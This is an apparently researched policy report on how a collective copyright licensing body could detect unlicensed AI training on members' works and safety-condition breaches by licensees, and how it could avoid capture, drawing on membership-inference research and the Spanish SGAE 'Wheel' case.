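A developer can evade a licensing body by using the corpus without a licence, or by taking a licence and breaking its safety conditions. Detecting unlicensed use is partly a technical problem, because a model trained on a book may predict its text more accurately than it otherwise would. The body can't tell from the model whether the developer skipped a safety test, so it needs access to the developer's records and staff.

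### How works reach an unlicensed model

| Route | Trace it leaves | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping websites or downloading pirated copies | Visits in publishers' server logs, and download records at the developer | Ask members to keep their logs for several years |
| Buying from a data broker | Invoices, contracts and any markers in the files | Require licensees to name their suppliers |
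| Using an affiliate's licensed or research copy | File transfers between the organisations | License named companies only, and mark each one's files differently |
| Training abroad | Contracts for computing, and the same traces in the model as training at home | Test the model wherever it is on sale |
| Learning from another model's outputs | Sometimes a watermark from the first model | Require licensees to watermark their outputs |

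Training abroad hides little from someone who can test the finished model, although the developer may not have needed permission in that country. The last route, training on another model's outputs, is the hardest to trace because the second model may never see the corpus. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines two models trained this way. The base model of one completed 54.6% of the problems in a maths test word for word when given the first 60% of each. The two later models showed almost no such recall, between 0.2% and 3.4%. They may have kept the benefit of the text while losing the wording that tests detect, though the evidence doesn't prove this.

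A watermark, here a hidden statistical preference for certain words, can carry over to a model trained on another model's outputs. In an experiment in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a model trained on watermarked outputs picked up the preference. The detector flagged about 80% of that model's texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from a model trained on unmarked outputs. But only the developer of the model that produces the outputs can add this watermark, so the licensing body would have to require it in the licence.

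### Planted markers

A rightsholder can prepare for a dispute by hiding something random in a work before releasing it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. A tester later ranks all billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each one appearing in that article. If the model never trained on the article, the real number could come anywhere in the ranking, so it has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the top 1,000. The tester can calculate this chance without knowing anything about the developer's data.

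A developer may have used the data even if tests of its model don't detect the marker. The developer may have removed the marker before training, or the model may not have memorised it. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), which planted made-up sequences in the training data of CroissantLLM, reports that models differ greatly in how much they memorise.

Newer methods hide the marker in the wording. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) had a language model write several versions of each text, then published one and kept the rest secret. A model trained on the published version should give it a higher probability than the others. The researchers added four marked collections to the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters. Each text appeared once, and each collection made up less than 0.001% of the data. The test detected all four, with p-values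 of 0.0007 or less. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the model had never seen the text.) But the tester needs the probabilities the model gives to each word, which many commercial services don't reveal.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, describe a marker that can be detected from the model's ordinary answers alone. They edit texts so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often, then check whether the model also pairs those words. With false accusations limited to 5%, they detected the marker in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 36 for the best other method that used only answers. They also found that Rastogi and colleagues' method can exceed its stated limit on false accusations.

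Huang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their marker still worked when marked text made up less than 5% of the training data, but a publisher's share of a large model's data could be far smaller. Bonnier's archive, for example, would be about 0.2% of Fan and colleagues' web collection.

Few novelists would let a model reword their sentences to add markers, and markers can't help with copies already in circulation. They would be more useful in the files that the licensing body delivers. If each of ten licensees received a differently marked copy, a marker found in an unlicensed developer's model would show whose copy had leaked.

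### Testing one text at a time

Most works carry no marker, so the body would have to test whether a model predicts their ordinary text unusually well, a method called membership inference. Suppose a model gives the words on a novel's first page an average probability of 30%, compared with 20% for similar pages that cannot have been in its training data. The model may have trained on the novel, but the page may also be easier to predict than the others, or the training data may include reviews that quote it.

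Researchers often grade these tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the strongest known methods, which compares the suspect model with others trained with and without the text. The study involved training more than 4,000 models, and no licensing body could afford to repeat that at the scale of a large commercial model. Under normal training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model, which had 1 billion parameters.

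Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be in a smaller model's training data, 287 were not in it. About half of all the texts tested were in the training data. If only one in ten had been, a test with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 78% of the texts it picked out.

Cheaper tests do no better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 of them on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. Results varied widely with the type of text. The more effective tests scored 0.90 on one set of worked maths problems but 0.50 on academic papers, which is no better than chance, so a body for journal publishers would learn nothing from them. The study did not cover novels or newspapers.

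Earlier papers often reported better results because they compared old texts with new ones. *CheckMIABench* (2026) describes a popular benchmark that treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as unseen. A method that didn't use the model identified 94.7% of the older articles, with a false positive rate of 5%, presumably because it had learned to tell old articles from new ones. Shi and colleagues found that AUC could change by up to 0.42, in either direction, when they stopped matching the two groups of texts for date, quality and vocabulary.

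### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference pools weak evidence from many texts to test whether a model trained on them, which suits a body that represents thousands of works. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes this as a much easier statistical problem than testing a single text. Suppose a test flags 55% of texts from the training data and 50% of other texts. A flag on one text is very weak evidence that the model trained on it. But out of 10,000 texts, the test would flag about 5,500 if the model had trained on all of them and about 5,000 if it had trained on none, and chance rarely moves the total by more than 100.

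Pooling also magnifies mistakes. If members' texts happen to be slightly easier to predict than the comparison texts, the test might flag 52% of them even if the developer never trained on any. The total of 5,200 would then look like strong evidence that it had.

In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) trained a model on some of one blogger's posts and ran the standard test on posts they had left out. In all five trials, the test wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on the omitted posts, because they covered different topics from the comparison posts. Their improved method generates imitation text for the comparison and corrects for differences that are visible in the text alone. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it gave the right answer on 16 text collections, both for texts used in training and for texts left out. Some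 results were close, such as a p-value of 0.06 for unused Stack Exchange posts, just above the 0.05 cutoff for concluding that a text was used.

These methods also need the model's word probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another method that uses only output text, and reports high detection rates with 5% false positives.

A positive test result for a collection doesn't show how many of its works the developer used. That number matters because American courts award statutory damages for each work. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of a collection used in training. Their average error was about 6 percentage points on one image generator, but they have not tested the method on text.

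### What a court could rely on

Documents are still the best evidence. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the *Bartz* ruling relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. The paper argues that membership tests are too fragile to support a case alone. In its experiments, the tests became much weaker when the training text was reworded but kept its meaning. Developers sometimes reword text to get more training data, so a weak result doesn't show that they were hiding anything.

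A court should also ask how often a test would give a positive result for a developer who hadn't trained on the text. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can measure this rate for ordinary text and a large commercial model, because they would have to retrain the model without that text. Even a comparison with an author's unpublished drafts can mislead, since other people may have quoted or discussed the published version.

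A planted marker avoids the problem if the body can prove that it chose the marker at random before publication. The body should leave a sealed list of its markers with an independent custodian and set a strict threshold for accusations. If it tested 40 innocent developers, it would expect to accuse two at the 5% level and 0.04 at the 0.1% level.

A long passage a model repeats almost word for word is also strong evidence, although the model may have learned it from someone else's copy. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8%, 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel from three commercial models, but 4% from a fourth. With eleven books still in copyright, they recovered 10% or less in most experiments. A body that represents less famous novels should expect to recover little, and that wouldn't show that a developer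 left them out of the training data. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the training texts that their test had correctly identified.

A well-designed dataset test would probably be most useful early in a case, to help persuade a judge to order the developer to hand over its records.

### Laws that make developers disclose

Disclosure laws could give rightsholders some of this evidence without a lawsuit. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. Under the Commission's template, developers list their main datasets and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped. A developer that scraped 2 million domains could leave out 1.8 million, so a small publisher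 can't conclude much from its absence from the summary. A novel scraped from a pirate site would appear under that site's domain, if at all.

The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let rightsholders subpoena a developer's training records through a court clerk to find out whether the developer had used their works. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court could presume it had copied the works. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026 (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). The bill was still pending in late November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January.

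California's AB 412 would require developers to document the copyrighted works they used and answer rightsholders' questions about their own works. The state Assembly passed it in 2025, and the Senate held it over until 2026. That legislative session has ended, so founders should check whether it became law before relying on it. A weaker California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a general description of their training data since January 2026.

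Opponents say nobody could compile the lists such laws require. Copyright automatically protects almost everything people write, no complete register of owners exists, and the same article may appear on dozens of sites. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed AB 412 partly because the work would burden small developers most.

This is a good objection to requiring a complete list of works and owners, but a weaker one to requiring answers about a particular text. *How Much Is Left Matters* searched the full training corpus of an open model, OLMo 2, for passages from a maths test. It found a 15-word passage from 183 of the 346 problems long enough to check. A developer that kept its training data could run a similar search for a rightsholder, though it would miss reworded text. Books from pirate libraries are easier to list, and the *Bartz* settlement came with a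 list of roughly 480,000 works. A licensing body could include a right to such searches in its licences without waiting for legislation.

### Licensees that break their safety conditions

| Source of information | What it is good at finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Missing tests, late notices and weak security | Forged records and anything outside the auditor's access |
| Whistleblowers | Forged records and pressure on testers | Breaches that nobody wants to report |
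| Published incident reports | Failures that the developer did not report to the body | Skipped tests that have not yet led to harm |

Audits should come first because the licensing body can schedule them. CLA's right to inspect a business customer's records twice a year is a reasonable model, but an AI licence should also let the auditor see the list of model releases and the testing contracts, and contact the testing organisation directly. The licence should require the developer to keep these records for several years and treat a refusal to show them as a breach.

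If the records are honest, a small audit can be enough to deter skipped tests. Suppose the invented developer releases eight model versions a year and divides its $15 million testing budget equally among them. Skipping one test saves it about $1.9 million. If it would owe $30 million in agreed damages when caught, a 6.25% chance of detection cancels the gain. An auditor who checks one version at random has a 12.5% chance of choosing the untested one. A developer that skipped all eight tests would be caught every time.

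Forged records are harder to detect. A developer could describe a three-day test as a 20-day one, and the people most likely to know are its own staff and the testers. California's frontier AI law protects some safety employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or within the company, but it doesn't clearly protect an engineer who tells a copyright body about a shortened test. The licence should stop the developer from using confidentiality agreements against anyone who reports a breach to the assessor. The body could also offer rewards, as the software industry group BSA does for reports of unlicensed software. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the assessor should check each one against the records before the body acts.

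Reading incident reports takes the body almost no effort, but the reports usually come late, as in the Medicare case. They are most useful as a check on the developer's notices. If a government agency describes an incident that the assessor never heard about, the developer either missed it or chose not to report it.

### How likely must detection be?

Suppose the invented developer can save $15 million a year by breaking its safety conditions. If it cares only about average profit, it will comply when

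chance of paying the penalty × penalty ≥ $15 million.

If a breach counts as copyright infringement, the US maximum of $150,000 in statutory damages per work comes to $1.5 billion for 10,000 works, and a 1% chance of paying that cancels a $15 million gain from the breach. If the developer would owe only $30 million in agreed damages, the chance of paying has to be 50% to cancel the same gain. Skipping a safety test usually breaches only the contract, so the 1% figure applies mainly to a developer that keeps copying works after the licensing body suspends its licence.

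The 1% figure also assumes that the court awards the maximum, which is unlikely, because judges and juries can choose much less.

| Award for each work | Total for 10,000 works | Chance needed to cancel a $15 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000, the most for wilful infringement | $1.5 billion | 1% |
| $30,000, the most for ordinary infringement | $300 million | 5% |
| $3,000, roughly the *Bartz* settlement | $30 million | 50% |
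| $750, the usual minimum | $7.5 million | Even certain detection is not enough |

At the *Bartz* rate, liability for infringement is no stronger a deterrent than the $30 million in agreed damages. A court might also refuse to enforce the agreed damages. The $2 million in the suspension clause could not offset a $15 million gain, so that clause relies mainly on suspension to deter evasion.

These figures are for 10,000 separate works that their owners registered in time. American law treats a compilation as one work, so 10,000 articles might count as far fewer if they come from the same collections. The body also has to catch the developer and then win in court. If it has a 20% chance of detecting the copying and a 50% chance of defeating a fair use defence, the developer faces only a 10% chance of paying.

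Audits, whistleblowers and incident reports can together detect more breaches than any one of them alone. If audits had a 30% chance of exposing a breach, whistleblowers 20% and incident reports 10%, and these chances were independent, the body would detect 49.6% of breaches (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). That is almost enough for the $30 million penalty. But a developer that deceives its auditors will probably also try to keep its staff quiet, so the true figure would be lower.

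A developer with no licence saves more, because it avoids the $50 million fee as well as the $15 million of testing. With a penalty of $3,000 a work and a 10% chance that the developer has to pay it, the body would need claims over about 217,000 works to offset the $65 million saving. The body may find it easier to get more of its members' works registered than to raise the chance of detection. At the same rates, every 10,000 additional works would add $3 million to the expected penalty.

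## Protect the body from capture

A licensing body that catches a developer skipping its tests still has to act on the evidence, which will usually cost the body's members money. A body is captured when the interests it is supposed to check, or one faction of its members, come to control its decisions. Four groups might capture a licensing body that sets safety conditions.

| Who captures the body | What they want | Warning sign |
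|---|---|---|
| Licensees that supply most of its income | Breaches without penalties | The assessor reports a breach by a large licensee, and the body sends no notice or keeps extending the deadline |
| Members who want higher fees | More money in return for weaker terms | A licensee's fee rises in the same renewal that drops a safety condition |
| The largest developers | Conditions that smaller rivals cannot afford | Large developers ask for stricter conditions, and no small ones sign |
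| Governments or campaigners | Power over developers for some other purpose | Nobody can describe the accident that a new condition would prevent |

### When a few licensees pay for everything

Suppose a body has five licensees that each pay $50 million a year. Suspending one costs members 20% of their $250 million income. A reserve of $100 million would replace the missing fee for two years, and the body could build it in four years by setting aside 10% of its income.

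Half that reserve might be enough if the suspension came early. After two years of saving, the body would have $50 million, and its members would be used to sharing $225 million a year. If the body stopped saving during the suspension, the $200 million a year from the other four licensees would fall only $25 million short of that.

Unequal fees are much harder to deal with. At 1% of revenue, a developer earning $50 billion would pay $500 million. If that developer replaced one of the five, it would supply 71% of the body's income, and a reserve covering two years of its fees would have to be $1 billion. Saving 10% of its income each year, the body would need more than 14 years to build that reserve.

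It could instead pay out the largest licensee's fee to members over five years, a fifth each year. After a few years of this, members would still receive $400 million in the first year of a suspension and $300 million in the second. But many would object to waiting years for money the body had already collected.

### How Spanish broadcasters recovered their fees

A licensee can also gain influence by becoming a member. SGAE, Spain's main authors' society, licenses music to the television groups Atresmedia and Mediaset, which own music publishers that were SGAE members. CNMC's *Acuerdo de no incoación y archivo de las actuaciones* (2023), a decision by Spain's competition authority, describes a complaint in which SGAE alleged that these publishers produced music in bulk and that the groups' channels played it in the small hours or at almost inaudible volume. Each broadcast earned the publisher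 a share of the fees that its parent company had paid.

Under deals signed in 2012, SGAE gave each group a 15% discount and let the group's publishers recover up to a third of what the group paid. On a standard fee of €100, a group would pay €85 and could get up to €28.33 back, for a net cost as low as €56.67.

Similar arrangements across Spanish television, known as "the Wheel", cost other members money. Music Business Worldwide's *Spanish collection society SGAE, plagued by corruption claims, kicked out* cites reports that the Wheel had taken 70% of SGAE's television money while reaching barely 1% of the audience. Four large publishers asked to withdraw their catalogues. In February 2020 a Spanish court was investigating the role of 14 television channels in a possible €100 million fraud (Del Valle, 2020, *Spain*).

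The authorities responded slowly and sometimes worked against each other. In a 2015 settlement with the competition authority, SGAE agreed to end the two groups' special treatment, but also to remove the cap on what their publishers could recover. A 2019 law set a new cap on payments for music with almost no audience, at 20% of what SGAE collected from each broadcaster. In 2018 the culture ministry had asked to take over SGAE temporarily, and an appeal over that request was still pending in March 2020. That month, Panorama Audiovisual's *Cultura y Deporte sanciona SGAE* (2020) reported that the ministry had fined SGAE €100,000 for refusing to reveal which members were leaving and how much their works earned.

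SGAE's peers put more pressure on it. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, proposed reforms in April 2018 and voted in May 2019 to expel SGAE for one year, citing discrimination and unfair distribution of royalties (CISAC, 2019). It readmitted SGAE in March 2021, after SGAE had held new board elections, adopted a code on conflicts of interest and set a 20% cap on royalties for night-time music (CISAC, 2021). CNMC (2024) has since announced a €6.4 million fine against SGAE for abusing its dominant position by pushing customers, in this case broadcasters, into what amounted to flat-rate fees.

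After SGAE applied the 2019 cap, the two television groups also resisted by deducting from their payments what they thought their publishers should have received. SGAE sued in October 2019, and in January 2021 a court ordered Mediaset to pay €21.8 million, most of which it had already paid on account. The suspension clause drafted earlier requires a suspended developer to keep paying, but the developer could withhold the fee in the same way. The reserve would support members while the body sued.

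In February 2022, days before SGAE's members were due to vote on dividing television money by audience and advertising, both groups announced that they would withdraw some of their rights. SGAE accused them of coordinating to obstruct the vote. The competition authority found a plausible innocent explanation and closed the case.

An AI developer could copy the Wheel cheaply. If the hypothetical developer's publishing arm added 2 million machine-written titles to the 8 million publications in the earlier example, and each title earned an equal share, the developer would recover 20% of its fee, or $10 million a year. A body should therefore refuse works without a human author and keep licensees and their affiliates out of its safety decisions. It should also exclude members with competing AI products from those decisions. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) notes that Getty introduced its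 own image generator shortly after suing over Stable Diffusion.

Germany's GEMA provides a precedent for such rules, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Spain*. In 1971 the European Commission accepted that GEMA could prevent music users from influencing it through its membership or supervisory board, if it used the least restrictive means. The Commission later accepted GEMA's ban on members sharing their royalties with broadcasters. GEMA had argued that a broadcaster could otherwise "virtually determine how much it pays".

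### Members who sell the safety terms

Vincent and colleagues would have one negotiation cover both conduct and payment, which makes it easy to trade one for the other. Suppose the invented developer offers to pay $60 million instead of $50 million if the body drops its testing condition. Dropping the condition saves the developer $15 million, so it still gains $5 million after the higher payment, and members get 20% more. The people whom the tests would protect have no say in the deal.

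The novelist would gain about 56 cents a year from this deal, and the publisher with 5% of the corpus would gain $500,000. If voting power depends on income, large publishers will probably accept the deal. Giving every member one vote would help only if ordinary members voted. When SGAE's members considered reforming its statutes in June 2019, only 1,356 of 18,000 eligible members took part, according to IQ Magazine's *SGAE suffers third statute reform failure*.

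That vote also shows the danger of requiring a large majority. The reform won 62.8% support but needed two-thirds, so it failed for the third time. A two-thirds rule would make safety conditions harder to trade away for higher fees, but also make bad conditions harder to remove. It seems better to take the conditions out of the fee negotiation and let a separate panel decide on them.

### Conditions that only large developers can afford

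Meeting the $15 million condition would cost a developer with $50 million in revenue 30% of that revenue, compared with 0.3% for the invented developer. The smaller developer's licence fee would be $500,000, so complying would cost 30 times as much as the licence. A large developer could sincerely support the condition and still benefit from having fewer rivals.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, gave a similar warning in March 2026 about a Senate Republican proposal that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), would rewrite copyright liability. He said it might exempt existing models, "locking in an oligopoly that would control all future AI" (S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability*, 2026). A licensing body could cause the same problem by applying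 its conditions only to developers that start training after it opens. It should ask established developers to meet the same conditions for the models they already sell.

Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence*, argue that large companies sometimes accept costs they could avoid because their rivals will suffer more. They ask why AI companies buy training licences while arguing in court that they don't need them. One possible answer is that the deals help establish a licensing market, which weakens the fair use defence for everyone, including start-ups that cannot afford to pay. They acknowledge that a company may also sign simply to avoid being sued. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the pending cases, so he has a professional interest in the fair use argument.

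Their best evidence comes from internet radio. When regulators first set royalties for webcasters, they relied on a deal between Yahoo and the record industry. Mark Cuban, who had worked on the deal at Yahoo, later said it was "designed so that there would be less competition". Small webcasters needed a royalty set as a percentage of their revenue, and the resulting rate was so unworkable for them that Congress suspended it and told the two sides to negotiate again.

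A costly standard can have this effect even if nobody intends it. YouTube built an automated copyright filter that the law did not require, and Lemley and Noti-Victor put its cost at around $100 million or more. They don't think YouTube necessarily built it to hurt competitors, but start-ups cannot easily afford such a filter, and copyright owners still pursue services that they think do too little.

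Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that a strict copyright precedent hurts a small developer only if someone sues that developer. Rightsholders mostly sue companies that can pay, because a case costs about the same whatever the defendant's size. But Jing makes an exception for collective licensing bodies, which could use standard licences and claims to pursue small developers cheaply, much as some patent owners send thousands of demand letters to small businesses. A body with safety conditions could therefore burden start-ups that individual publishers would never have bothered to sue.

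A collective body can also help small developers. *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (Peukert, 2025) points out that negotiating and auditing large content deals requires specialist teams, and that exclusive deals can shut rivals out. Peukert wants standard terms for all qualified developers, probably through a statutory licence, with larger developers paying more. A statutory licence would remove the body's power to refuse access, but a voluntary body could still offer a standard, non-exclusive licence with a percentage fee.

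The main way to address the worry about oligopoly is to scale the body's conditions to what a model can do. The body could require a short screening test for every model and the full programme only for those that cross a published danger threshold. The table uses an assumed screening cost of $200,000 a year.

| Yearly cost | Developer with revenue of $5 billion | Developer with revenue of $50 million |
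|---|---|---|
| Licence fee at 1% | $50 million | $500,000 |
| Full safety condition | $15 million, or 0.3% of revenue | $15 million, or 30% of revenue |
| Screening only | $200,000, or 0.004% of revenue | $200,000, or 0.4% of revenue |

Scaling works well for most small developers, whose models would presumably stay below the threshold. It doesn't help a small developer whose model crosses the threshold, and exempting that developer would defeat the purpose of the condition. The body could pay for that developer's tests from the other licensees' fees. Testing for one small developer would use 6% of the $250 million from five large developers and cost the novelist about 83 cents a year. Members might accept that for one small developer but probably not for five.

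### Safety conditions used for other purposes

Spain's culture ministry authorises bodies like SGAE and can demand information from them. Those powers are useful against a badly run body, but a government could also use them to press a body to cut off a developer that had annoyed the government. Legislators who help a body may also want something in return. The Senate proposal that Lemley criticised is meant to protect "children, creators, conservatives and communities", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A body that got its powers from such a bill might struggle to limit its conditions to safety.

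Campaigners could also capture the body from inside, as members. If each member had one vote, 679 of SGAE's 18,000 members would be a majority at its 2019 turnout. Authors who oppose all AI training might organise that many votes for a test that no model could pass, which would turn a safety condition into a ban. The body's statutes should therefore list the kinds of harm that conditions may address, and require anyone proposing a condition to explain in writing how it would reduce one of them.

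### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Directive 2014/26/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets minimum rules for running licensing bodies. Each body must have a general assembly of its members, which appoints the directors and decides how to share out the money. A separate supervisory function must monitor the managers, and the different kinds of members must have fair and balanced representation in it. Managers and supervisors must declare their conflicts of interest every year, including any stake in the body and what it pays them. The body must also publish an annual report with its accounts and information on licences it has refused.

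These rules would expose some capture but leave gaps. They do not require anyone in the body's supervisory function to be independent of the members. The yearly declarations cover the people who run the body, but not member companies that are also its customers. The annual report must cover refusals, but a captured body's worst failures may be breaches it ignored, which the report need not cover. The directive also relies heavily on the members' assembly, but in 2019 SGAE's assembly failed to pass changes needed to comply with EU law.

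The directive allows a body to limit members' votes only according to how long they have belonged and how much money they receive, so a European body may not be able to take away a member's vote for also being a licensee. But the directive does not reserve decisions on licence conditions for the assembly, so the statutes could let a panel that excludes licensees set them. A body must normally distribute money within nine months of the end of the year it was collected. That makes it hard to spread a fee over five years, and members would have to approve deductions for a reserve.

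### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | Problem it mainly addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety panel with fixed terms | Members selling the conditions | Salaries, and lost income when the panel orders a suspension |
| Outside certifier | Licensees pressing the body to overlook breaches | Assessors' fees, and delays when assessors are scarce |
| Published decisions | Leniency towards large licensees, and conditions with unrelated aims | Legal checks, and some developers' reluctance to sign |
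| Appeal rights | Unfair treatment of small or unpopular developers | Delay, which large developers can exploit |
| Revenue reserve | Dependence on large licensees | $25 million a year for four years in the example above |
| Expiry dates for conditions | Outdated conditions that protect large developers or serve a past campaign | Regular disputes over renewal |

The panel is the most important safeguard because members cannot sell a condition they do not control. It could have five people serving single six-year terms, none of whom has recently worked for a licensee or a large publisher. With single terms, nobody has to please the board to be reappointed. The board could still underfund the panel, so the statutes should guarantee its budget. A budget of $1 million a year would take 0.4% of the income from five licensees. A panel that doesn't bear the cost of a suspension may be too strict,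 but members can protect themselves by building the reserve first.

An outside certifier makes it harder for the body to deny that a breach took place, provided the panel appoints the certifier and pays it from a charge on all licensees. The certifier cannot make the body act on a finding, but publishing decisions helps with that and takes little work. The body should publish each breach the certifier finds and its own response, perhaps after 90 days so that the developer can fix any security flaw first. Anyone could then check whether large licensees got more time than small ones.

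If only developers can appeal, the body will learn that being lenient is safer than enforcing the rules. Members and outside evaluators should therefore also be able to appeal when the body ignores a breach. A 30-day limit on appeal decisions would reduce the delay, and the ban on copying should stay in force during the appeal unless the appeal panel lifts it.

Conditions could expire after three years unless the safety panel renews them and publishes its reasons. This would remove tests that had become useless but still kept small developers out. However, a developer could get rid of a good condition by delaying the panel's decision, so a condition under review should stay in force for up to six months after its expiry date.
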